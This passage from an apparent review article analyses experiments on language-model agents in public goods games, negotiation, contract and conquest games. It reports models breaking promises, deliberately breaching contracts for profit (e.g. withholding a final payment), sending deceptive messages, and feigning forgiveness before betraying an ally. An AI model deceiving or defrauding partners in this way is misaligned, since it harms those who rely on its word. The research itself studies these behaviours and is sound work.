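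Grok's improvement with public messages shows that its low contributions are not a fixed trait. This is not evidence that cooperators can persuade a defector to cooperate, because all five players were Grok and all five gained from agreeing. If everyone contributes c tokens, each player ends the round with 20 + 0.6c, which is 31.4 tokens at Grok's average contribution with public messages and 20.2 at its average without messages.

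Seyedin and colleagues conclude that private messages can be worse than none, because Gemini cooperated in 55.5 per cent of rounds without messages and only 31.5 per cent with private ones. They suggest that private channels encourage side deals, while public messages create norms. The evidence that private messages do harm is weak, however, because Gemini cooperated in 96 per cent of rounds in one test without messages and 55.5 per cent in the other, a larger gap than the one attributed to private messages. If the higher figure is more typical, public messages hardly changed how often Gemini contributed. Grok seldom contributed in either of its tests without messages, so its rise to 95 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance.

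### Steadier play between small models

Lorè and colleagues also tested agreement between copies of the same model, using four small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Pairs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or one of three other games, without knowing when the game would end. Each prompt presented the game in one of six settings, such as business or international relations. In half of the pairs, each player wrote one sentence before every round, and both players saw both messages before choosing.

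On average, messages reduced the rate at which players switched moves between rounds from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the rate fell by 45.8 percentage points. Across the four games, players also chose the option representing cooperation 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

Much of this improvement came from stopping the models from switching options almost every round. Without messages, Qwen switched 94.4 per cent of the time and Granite 91.7 per cent, whereas a player who chooses at random, independently in each round, switches at most half the time. They alternated even in the game Harmony, where one option is better whatever the other player does. Both players often alternated in step, which tit-for-tat cannot produce. With this study's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, players who alternate in step between cooperating and defecting average 2 points a round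 each, while steady cooperators earn 3. The messages therefore helped these pairs without either player giving up a profitable defection.

Lorè and colleagues also found signs that the content of messages matters. In Qwen and Falcon, they identified a pattern of internal activity that separates messages about mutual benefit from messages that put the sender first. When they removed this pattern while the models chose their moves, the models switched moves more often. The effect of a message's wording also depended on what the partner had just done, so the models were not simply reacting to the presence of extra text. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, but significantly less steady in five, all with social or team settings.

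### Misunderstandings in repeated negotiation

Yao, Zou and Hawkins studied a game in which players, unlike those in the prisoner's dilemma, do not know each other's payoffs, so messages can also convey information about them. Two agents share a supply of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need particular mixtures of them. Each agent can send up to five messages before both submit their purchases at the same time. If the purchases together exceed the supply of any resource, neither agent earns anything. Each game lasts four rounds.

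The researchers used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and varied how far the two agents' goals conflicted. With strong conflict, the best joint plan yields half of what the agents could earn in total if each had the supply to itself, and with no conflict it yields the full amount. The table shows joint earnings as a share of the best possible, and the share of rounds in which purchases stayed within the supply.

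| Conflict between goals | Earnings, silent | Earnings, with talk | Within supply, silent | Within supply, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

This is the clearest evidence that talking helps agents share a resource, and it comes from newer models than the GovSim result. But neither agent was told to be greedy, and the silent agents lacked information they needed.

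Agents also often failed to coordinate when they could talk. An automated judge found that agents had abandoned an agreement in 41.7 per cent of the rounds where purchases exceeded the supply. In some of these cases, the agent that had proposed a division worked out a new plan without mentioning its proposal. In others, an agent bought whatever would earn it the most after the other had accepted its plan.

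Yao, Zou and Hawkins mainly attribute the broken agreements to a failure to act on a shared understanding, but they acknowledge that they did not separate such failures from deliberate defection. Cheating by taking more than agreed makes sense in this game only as a gamble that some of the resource will be left over, because exceeding the supply leaves the cheater with nothing too. But ignorance of the other side's needs doesn't explain the broken agreements. When the researchers showed one pair of models both sets of projects in advance, misunderstandings of each other's plans fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent of rounds, while abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent.

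An insider in a fishery would have the same difficulty interpreting a broken promise. A partner who agrees to take 10 tons and then takes 20 may be an outsider, or may have failed to connect the agreement with its next decision. Repeating the agreed limit just before the harvest could help if the partner failed to make that connection, but might do nothing if the partner is an outsider.

### Bargaining without words

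Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested whether words affect how two bargaining agents divide their gains. A buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with the same model playing both sides in each negotiation. They then ran all 2,160 negotiations again with numerical offers only.

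Removing words reduced agreement only slightly, from 98.9 to 96.4 per cent, and the agents achieved 92.8 per cent of the possible joint profit, down from 95.4 per cent. The silent agents in this study could still exchange offers for up to ten rounds, whereas those in Yao, Zou and Hawkins's game had to choose without exchanging anything. Unlike cheap talk, an offer also becomes a contract if the other side accepts it.

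Differences between providers persisted when the models negotiated without messages. In the original negotiations, buyers received on average 40 per cent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu conclude that these tendencies do not come from language alone, since they also appear in the numbers the models propose and accept. Removing messages made no detectable difference for five of the nine models, but it did change the results for others. The share received by GPT-5-mini buyers rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent, while sellers did better with Google's two stronger models.

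The study has no outsider, so it does not test whether a greedy bargainer can be persuaded to yield. But it suggests that a polite or stubborn tone may be a poor predictor of how a model will bargain.

### Promises and deception

An outsider deceives the insiders only if it says something false and they are harmed by acting on it. Most of the available evidence concerns only the false statements.

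Across all of Seyedin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen made 143 explicit promises, such as promising to contribute 15 tokens, and broke 19 of them (13.3 per cent). The researchers report that this rate is about ten times that of any other model. By their own standard, Qwen kept the other 124 promises, although they describe it as a model that promises to contribute and then gives nothing. Qwen made some of its promises in games with a manager who could punish, which may have made those promises easier to keep.

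A broader measure also counts vague statements. GPT-4o-mini converted each statement of intent into a number of tokens, and the researchers counted a deception if the actual contribution differed from that number by more than 5 tokens or by more than a quarter. In groups without a manager, the measure flagged 33.5 per cent of Qwen's statements when messages were public and 20.3 per cent when players could also write privately. The conversion is rough, since it treats a general remark in favour of cooperation as a promise of about 17.5 tokens. A player who makes such a remark and then gives 10 tokens is counted as deceiving the group.

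Accountability affected some models more than others. When a manager punished players in full view, the measure flagged no statements by Claude, GPT-4o or Grok. When punished players did not learn who had punished them or why, the rates were 2.0 per cent for Claude, 2.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 4.3 per cent for Grok. Qwen's rate was about 21 per cent in both conditions.

Qwen may have deceived less when it played with four Claudes. Only 2.0 per cent of that group's statements counted as deceptive, or at most four of up to 200 public statements across two games. Even if all four came from Qwen, its rate would be 10 per cent, half its rate among other Qwens, assuming it made a statement in every round. This is very little data, and it does not show whether the Claudes ever contributed more because of something false Qwen had told them.

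Shi and colleagues report a much higher figure, with models departing from their public announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six one-shot games, among them small versions of the public goods game and the fishery. Each prompt listed what every player had announced, and the model then chose its move in private.

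The models might not break more than half of the promises they make themselves, because the researchers assigned these announcements and tested every possible combination, including ones that no sensible player would make. A model that always kept its tokens in the public goods game would count as lying whenever its assigned announcement was above zero. Some departures also helped the group, such as taking fewer fish than announced. Shi and colleagues argue that models that ignore assigned commitments would probably ignore their own too, but a model that writes its own promise can choose one that matches its planned action.

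When they broke an announcement, most of the models usually showed no sign in their reasoning of recognising that they were breaking a promise. This fits the theory, according to which a player in a one-shot game should treat cheap talk as irrelevant to its choice. It makes little difference to an insider who relies on a promise whether the other player lied or disregarded what it had said.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) uses a design better suited to studying deception. Agents make their own promises in repeated games and also plan in private, so the researchers can check whether an agent making a promise already intended to break it. A full test of whether talk helps an outsider would also need a version of the games without conversation, to show how much the insiders lose by listening.

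### Talking to a selfish player

The prisoner's dilemma experiment in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, July 2025) comes closest to testing whether talk changes an outsider. The researchers gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, hidden from the other agent, and ran every possible pairing with and without messages. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and they played games of one or ten rounds with prompts in English, Arabic or Vietnamese.

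Of the 4,320 games, 1,440 should have paired a cooperative agent with a selfish one, half of them with messages. This should be enough to show whether a selfish agent defects less when a cooperative one can talk to it. But the main results give the two players' combined penalty (lower is better), which can't answer that question. The table shows this total for one round in each of the three versions of the game.

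| What the two players do | Conventional | Harsh | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Only the selfish agent defects | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both defect | 12 | 16 | 16 |

If talk lowers the total, the selfish agent may have started to cooperate, or the cooperative agent may have stopped retaliating and let the selfish one exploit it. In the conventional version, the second change lowers the total from 12 to 10. In the harsh version, the total is the same whether talk has persuaded the selfish agent to cooperate or helped it deceive and exploit a trusting partner.

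Messages had mixed effects for all pairings combined. They lowered Llama's penalties in Arabic and in most of the English games, but raised them in Vietnamese. GPT-4o's penalties were generally slightly higher with messages in all three languages. In the ten-round games, Llama tended to defect more after the first round when the agents could not talk, and messages helped sustain cooperation. Messages made less difference for GPT-4o, which defected more as the game went on.

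Games with a selfish agent tended to have higher penalties, especially in English and Vietnamese when the agents could talk. This doesn't support the idea that talking persuades selfish agents to cooperate, but it doesn't rule it out, because the gap in penalties could have widened if talking helped pairs of cooperative agents more. Buscemi and colleagues also plot the agents' choices round by round, but they use the plot to compare the two models, not the two personalities. Separating the selfish agents' moves from their partners' in the existing game logs could settle much of this.

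The same researchers also tested a game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In theory, talking is more likely to help here than in a one-shot dilemma. Yet GPT-4o learned to coordinate over ten rounds without messages and did worse with them, so talking can apparently hurt coordination even when both players want to agree.

The other studies each lack a comparison. GovSim's greedy newcomer could always talk to the insiders, and the groups that Piatti and colleagues tested without conversation had no newcomer. Seyedin and colleagues tested Qwen in silence with other Qwens, but not with four Claudes. The mixed group played only two games, both with messages, so repeating them in silence would take little effort. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether communication promotes cooperation or makes manipulation easier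 in games about sustainability.

There is very little evidence that talking changes a committed defector's behavior. GovSim's newcomer did cut its catch after a discussion, but it would have gained little by emptying the lake. Qwen contributed a lot when grouped with four Claudes, but it may have been responding to their contributions rather than their messages. A stronger test would use an outsider that profits from taking too much even after the insiders respond, and would compare its catch when they can and can't talk to it. The test would also have to record the insiders' catches, since an outsider could keep the lake full by persuading them to take less, without changing its own behavior.

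## Negotiation with a greedy or contract-breaking party

In the fishery, an outsider can take what it wants without anyone's agreement. A greedy negotiator needs the other parties to accept its terms, and they can refuse. Whether they should refuse depends on their fallback, which is what a party gets if there is no deal. Suppose an insider's fallback is 40 points:

- Accepting an offer of 55 points gains it 55 − 40 = 15 points.
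- Accepting an offer of 30 points loses it 40 − 30 = 10 points.

The fallback limits what a greedy party can take, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a fair share. A greedy party that knows the insider's fallback is worth 40 points can offer 41 and keep the rest. The insider must then either accept a gain of one point or risk losing it by holding out for more. The outsider also has a fallback, and if it is better than any possible deal, the insiders cannot bargain with the outsider.

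A party can accept fair terms and break them later, so an insider needs to know when to refuse a deal and when to stop honouring one.

### A greedy party among six

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a role-play exercise used to teach negotiation. The figures below come from the 2024 revision. In one version, a company wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with a ministry that would fund the project, an environmental group, a trade union, neighbouring cities and the city's governor. The six parties have to settle five issues, such as the size of the grant and the effect on wildlife. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

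Each party has secret scores for the options, with a maximum total of 100, and a minimum score for an acceptable deal. After 24 turns of discussion, the company proposes a final deal. It passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry. In the ordinary game, 55 of the 720 possible deals pass. If the final deal fails, each party normally gets its minimum score.

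The software compares each party's score from the final deal with that party's minimum, instead of having the parties vote. The results therefore show whether the company found a deal that the others ought to accept, but not whether they would have refused a bad one.

In the ordinary game, the prompts instruct all six parties to compromise. In other versions, one or two parties are told to maximise their own scores while still seeking a deal. In two more versions, one party is a saboteur with a fallback score above 100, so it always does better if the talks fail. Its instructions suggest isolating one party by pushing for deals that party will oppose. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

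| Group | Final deal passed | Final deal satisfied all six |
|---|---|---|
| All six compromise | 81% | 33% |
| Environmental group greedy | 57% | 30% |
| Company greedy | 27% | 9% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project greedy | 65% | 15% |
| Saboteur chooses its target | 63% | – |
| Saboteur has an assigned target | 58% | – |

With 20 runs of each version, only the fall to 27 per cent is clearly too large to be due to chance. The company writes the final deal, so no other party can correct its greed afterwards. The results with a saboteur are also hard to compare with those of the ordinary game, because the deal had to satisfy all five other parties, whereas the ordinary rule lets the company leave out any one of four.

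The greedy party sometimes benefited from its demands. In one run, the parties agreed on the deal that gave it its highest score. In another, the company accepted a demand to enhance the environment, which earned it no points, when preserving the environment would have earned it 7. This concession lowered the company's score from 56 to 49, below its minimum of 55. The company hoped to make up the difference with a 10-point bonus for unanimous agreement. Its instructions were to be accommodating, so the run shows how a greedy party can exploit that instruction, but GPT-4 might bargain differently without it.

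The greedy environmental group bargained mildly. In one logged message, it offered to support the others on the grant, the jobs and the compensation if they supported it on the environment. It had no stake in those three issues, so it gave up nothing by making the offer.

The saboteur did more harm when it was assigned a target than when it chose its own. The assigned target scored less on average in the company's proposals. The attack worked best when the saboteur wanted some of the same things as the company and the ministry. When the saboteur chose its own target, the other parties often ignored it and kept to what most parties wanted. Some noted in their private reasoning that its proposals differed from everyone else's.

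### What a veto can achieve

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had the parties cast actual votes. In each game, one of three representatives chooses a single final offer from four plans, and the offer passes only if all three vote for it. First, the representative who stands to lose from the proposer's favourite plan can publicly request another. All three run on the same model, and each has instructions to maximise its own group's points. One game had these payoffs:

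| Plan | Proposer | Second party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second party | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second party vetoed the offer, which would have left it 9 points below its fallback. The proposer therefore got 41 points when it could probably have had 57. The second party avoided a loss but could not put either compromise to a vote.

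In 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the party at risk always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered one in only six. Ali then gave a second copy of the proposer the same information plus the number of parties that would gain from each plan, and this copy offered such a plan in 31 games. Some of the apparent greed was therefore a failure to consider how the others would vote. But picking a plan at random would have done almost as well, since two of the four plans benefited everyone.

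Across both versions, the parties at risk rejected all 83 offers that would have lost them points, and all 37 offers that benefited everyone passed. This is partly due to the design, since each voter saw its payoff from the offer next to its fallback, and Ali had first screened the model to make sure it rejected losing offers.

In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, some games put the parties' interests in conflict. Under majority rule, which gave no single party a veto, 15 of 24 offers passed in these games, and all 15 left one party worse off than its fallback. When all three parties had to agree, only two of 24 offers passed, and both benefited everyone.

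### Contracts between a customer and a supplier

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies both agreeing on a contract and carrying it out. In its main setting, a customer with $200 wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer, who has to buy the ingredients. They negotiate in ordinary language, and if they don't agree, both keep the money they started with. The contract runs for eleven weeks, with the customer paying in odd-numbered weeks and the caterer delivering in even-numbered ones. The two sides cannot talk or renegotiate after signing, and no outside authority enforces the contract, unlike the binding agreements in the next section.

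The study, first released in August 2026, tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were instructed to maximise their own earnings. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. But 15.1 per cent of these contracts were not expected to leave both sides better off than their fallbacks, so at least one side should have considered walking away. The problem was worst when ingredient prices, spoilage and deliveries were highly uncertain. Even then, a simple program that gradually made concessions could find contracts that benefited both sides.

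Sajja and colleagues studied how models carry out contracts by giving them 180 prepared contracts and programmed partners. One partner honours the contract until the model breaks it, then stops paying or delivering. This is a form of conditional cooperation, similar to grim trigger. Another partner never pays or delivers anything.

### When the partner cheats at once

After the partner cheated, the models broke the contract in return in 89.5 to 100 per cent of the games where they could. On average, they kept to the contract in at most 22.2 per cent of the weeks after the partner's first breach. Sajja and colleagues conclude that the models are fairly robust to exploitation.

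For suppliers, however, the 100 per cent figure means little, because a model counts as having responded if it breaks the contract even once after the partner has. A comparison program that never retaliates also scored 100 per cent as a supplier, presumably because it ran out of money for ingredients. The amounts lost are more informative. The table shows what each player ended with against the cheat. The customer's figure is its remaining money plus the value of any food it received, and the supplier's is its profit.

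| Player | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 127.9 | −19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 145.8 | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 143.3 | 0.0 |
| Program that stops after a breach | 143.7 | 0.0 |
| Program that never retaliates | 54.6 | −28.4 |

Without a contract, the customer would have kept its $200. Even the program that stops after a breach lost about $56, because the customer has to pay before it learns whether the supplier will deliver. A supplier can avoid any loss because it sees whether the first payment has arrived before it buys ingredients.

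GPT-5.6 Sol made full use of this advantage, but Claude Opus 5 did not. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost more than two-thirds as much money as the program that never retaliates. A model can therefore respond to cheating in every game but do so too late to protect most of its money.

### When the partner keeps its word

The same models often broke the contract first when playing with the honest partner. The table shows how often, and how many of these breaches a judge classified as deliberate.

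| Model | Customer broke first | Of those, deliberate | Supplier broke first | Of those, deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 28.9% | 50.0% |

As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol usually withheld the last payment after the supplier had delivered everything. The supplier then had no later delivery to withhold, so the customer's position was like that of a player in the known last round of a prisoner's dilemma. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol honoured the contract in 83 per cent of the weeks before any breach by the supplier. It ended with 366.1 points, compared with 343.8 for the program that keeps its word.

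A Claude Opus 5 supplier gave a similar reason for stopping deliveries. It kept to the contract until the remaining payments would no longer cover the cost of the ingredients, then judged that losing those payments was cheaper than delivering.

Difficult contracts do not explain most of these breaches. A program that tried to honour the contract failed as a supplier in only 2.8 per cent of games and was never the first to breach it as a customer. The models also broke contracts about equally often whether the terms were easy or hard to meet.

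The evidence that the breaches were deliberate comes from a single reading by another model, Claude Opus 5.5. It read the reasoning from the week of each model's first breach, together with the record of orders, deliveries and payments, and labelled the breach as deliberate underperformance for profit, a failure of planning, or a misreading of the contract. Sajja and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. Opus 5.5 could take a model's written reasoning too literally, and one of the models it judged came from its own developer. It also had no usable reasoning for 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer, so the 94.9 per cent figure covers only the other 99.

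The labels matter most for suppliers, who can fail by accident if they run out of ingredients or cash. On these figures, Claude Opus 5 deliberately broke the contract in about 67 of 180 games as a supplier, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in eight. Customers are less likely to fail by accident, and the judge found no planning failures among them.

In all these cases, the models were told to maximise earnings, and their instructions did not say that they should keep contracts. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to break a contract first, or said that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell substantially and most of the extra earnings disappeared. An owner who wants a reliable agent therefore has to ask for one and accept a lower profit, at least if the agent will never meet the partner again.

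The contract's setting also mattered. The researchers rewrote the catering game as a hotel-cleaning contract and an AI-hosting contract, with larger sums but the same structure. Across both roles and all types of partner, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 32 per cent of the catering games, 44 per cent of the hotel games and 57 per cent of the hosting games. A customer who relied on the catering result would badly underestimate the risk in the hosting version, although Sajja and colleagues describe behavior as qualitatively consistent across the three settings.

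### Hard bargainers

A party can exploit its partner without breaking a contract, by refusing to compromise until the other side gives way. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, presented at a 2025 workshop, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues examined how models divide items that each side values differently. They compared nine versions of language models with simpler programs, including a rigid one called Tough.

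An empirical meta-game treats the choice of a bargaining agent as a move in a larger game. Researchers simulate negotiations to estimate how well each agent does against every other, then look for an equilibrium, a mixture of agents from which nobody would gain by switching to another. An agent that earns much less than the alternatives against such a mixture is a poor choice, even if it does well against copies of itself.

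OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best combination of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models showed systematic weaknesses against the Tough strategy. A rigid opponent can hurt a bargainer by getting it to accept too little or by leaving it with no deal when even a small share would have beaten its fallback. The models made fewer obvious mistakes when the prompt gave more strategic advice.

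The exploiting party can also just be a more capable model. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) covers more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. More capable agents increased the total value of the deals but also extracted more from weaker partners. A weaker party could therefore be worse off facing a stronger agent, even though the two produced more together. Giving agents more computing time to reason did not reliably improve their bargaining.

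### Alliances in a conquest game

In the contract experiments, a breach is easy to see because the money or the food does not arrive. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game based on the board game Risk, where deception is harder to detect. Four players fight over twelve territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two of the four regions. Players see only the territories they control or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation with an opponent, and it can also send troops to support an opponent. Agreements are not binding, and only one player can win.

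The researchers used six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They also had 40 people play 82 games, each against three models. The table compares the people with the six-model average and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same starting positions.

| Measure | People | Average of the models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
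| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | – | 20.2% | 31.2% |

The paper's introduction gives the first figure for people as 73.5 per cent, but by either figure people walked away more often than the models did. O'Neill and colleagues also describe people as significantly less reliable partners, though the difference is statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, not for the average of the models. The researchers identified deception from the models' private reasoning, so they have no comparable figure for people.

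In one game, Yellow hid a conflicting goal from Blue, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, renewed the alliance to get Blue's support, and then betrayed Blue to win. A forgiveness rate would count the renewed alliance as forgiveness, even though Yellow was preparing to defect again.

Deception also raised win rates on average. When O'Neill and colleagues prompted one agent to deceive opponents where necessary, the share of its negotiations that included a deceptive message rose from 21 to 83 per cent, and its win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. Its opponents did not respond strongly enough to cancel this gain. The agent still kept 62 per cent of its agreements, down from 71 per cent, so much of its deception must have involved something other than broken promises, such as hiding its goal.

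The other agents could have seriously hurt the deceiver's chances of winning by refusing to negotiate with it. An agent that was barred from negotiating with anyone won only 12.3 per cent of games. The researchers imposed that ban, so the result shows how much exclusion would hurt a deceiver, but not whether other agents would organise it.

### Guarding against a cheat and keeping one's word

As a supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at protecting itself from a cheating customer, and as a customer it was the most likely to cheat an honest supplier. As a customer, Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to stop paying a cheating supplier and the least likely to withhold money from an honest one. Claude's behavior as a supplier does not fit a single scale from trusting to ruthless, because it lost the most to the cheating customer and also broke its word most often with the honest one.

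In the conquest game, by contrast, the models kept their agreements at least about as often as people did but were easy to deceive. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the average model but also sent deceptive messages more often, so a model that keeps its promises more often is not always more honest.

A test against an opponent that always defects therefore measures only whether a model can protect itself. A model can pass such a test perfectly and still become the uncooperative party when a cooperative partner can no longer respond, as GPT-5.6 Sol did once all the food had arrived. The same problem can affect price pacts between sellers in longer market simulations, because these also depend on each party keeping its word when breaking it would be more profitable.

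Changing the order of payments would not remove the temptation. If the customer had to make its last payment before the last delivery, the supplier could keep the money and deliver nothing.

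## Punishment, reputation and binding agreements

In the contract experiments, a customer could withhold the last payment because nobody enforced the contract. Other experiments gave players a way to act against a defector, such as a fine, a record of past moves or an agreement that the software enforces.

Fines work well at getting people to contribute to a shared pot. In a common version of the public goods game, four people play ten rounds. Each gets 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. People usually contribute about half their tokens at first and less as the game goes on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites human experiments in which final-round contributions averaged 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 when players could pay to punish each other.

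A player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12, because contributing them would have returned only 8. In Teo's version of the game, a punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target, so four points cancel the gain. An insider who pays for all four still gains overall if the outsider then contributes everything in the next round, which brings each insider 8 more tokens. But every insider would be better off if somebody else paid, and nobody profits from punishing in the last round. Economists call a player who contributes but leaves the punishing to others a second-order free-rider.

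### A punishment stage for language models

In June 2026, Teo reported on an experiment that added a punishment stage for agents running on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024. After seeing the contributions, each agent could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the other three. The table shows average contributions in the final round and Teo's measures of whom the agents punished and whether they retaliated.

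| Model size, in billions of parameters | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Targeting slope | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

Punishment did not raise contributions at any size. Teo also gave four of the models the same penalty under four names: deduction, fee, points and punishment. The name sometimes made a large difference, but no name consistently led to higher contributions. The 14-billion model, for example, contributed 5.9 tokens with "points" and 10.7 with "punishment". Only the 7-billion model with "fee" contributed more than it had without a penalty, and only by half a token.

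The targeting slope is the extra punishment a player received for each extra token it contributed. Three of the six models had a positive slope, meaning that their agents punished players more the more they contributed. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. However, the slopes are unstable. The 7-billion-parameter model's slope was −0.54 in the first round but positive overall.

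Some people punish generous players too, often in revenge for earlier punishment. To test whether agents retaliate, Teo calculated the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was close to zero for every model, but the printed punishment prompt lists only the current round's contributions. An agent reading it would not know whether it had been punished before, or by whom, so the test can't show whether these models would retaliate if they knew.

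The prompts could also explain why punishment failed to raise contributions. The punishment stage does not appear in any of the contribution prompts in Teo's appendix, and Teo writes that the appendix reproduces every prompt exactly. If so, agents chose their contributions without knowing that others could punish them, and the threat of punishment could not deter them unless they suspected it from reported earnings that looked too low.

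The program that converted the agents' free-text answers into numbers also recorded zero punishment whenever it found no number. False zeros pull both the slope and the correlation towards zero. Teo treats the recorded amounts as minimums and expects little effect on either measure, but if the program missed half the answers at random, it would halve the slope.

### Choosing a group that can punish

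In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a 15-round game without talking to each other. At the start of each round, each agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The software multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result among that group's members.

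Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 further tokens. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. The paper mentions these 20 tokens only for the sanctioning group, but the reported payoffs make sense only if agents in both groups received them. Every agent therefore ends a round with 52 tokens if all contribute everything and nobody punishes, and with 40 if nobody contributes.

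The researchers ran the experiment between January and March 2025. They compared conventional models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted an agent as free-riding in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff | Chose sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
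| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
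| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found four patterns over time. The four conventional models contributed more as the game went on. The o1-mini agents left the sanctioning group and stopped contributing. With low or medium reasoning, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and high-reasoning o3-mini swung between cooperation and defection. These last two models played only one game each, so the evidence of free-riding by reasoning models comes mainly from o1-mini. The contrast between o1-mini and Llama held when the researchers changed the game's parameters and when they presented the game as a story.

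People in the original version of this experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and nearly all of them ended up in the sanctioning group. They punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. Influencing a free-rider takes more tokens with rewards than with punishment. In a group of seven, a player gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping 20. The others can cancel this gain with about 5 tokens of punishment, but need to spend about 15 on rewards to make contributing equally attractive.

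A model with a low ratio can still have punished. Rewards only move tokens between players, while each token spent on punishment destroys 4, including itself. The gap between what the contributions should have earned and what the agents received therefore shows how much they punished. Llama agents each spent roughly 1 token per round on punishment, and high-reasoning o3-mini agents spent about 2.6. The o3-mini agents ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished.

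All seven agents in a game apparently ran on the same model, so the study shows which models set up penalties among copies of themselves, but not whether those penalties would work on an outsider running on a different model. The researchers also changed the agents' labels every round, so a punisher could not track an offender from one round to the next.

### A free-rider beyond the reach of punishment

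In that experiment, a free-rider who stays out of the sanctioning group also loses access to its pot. The problem is harder if the outsider can avoid punishment and still draw on the shared resource. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) included a game with this structure in its April 2026 tests of 41 open models.

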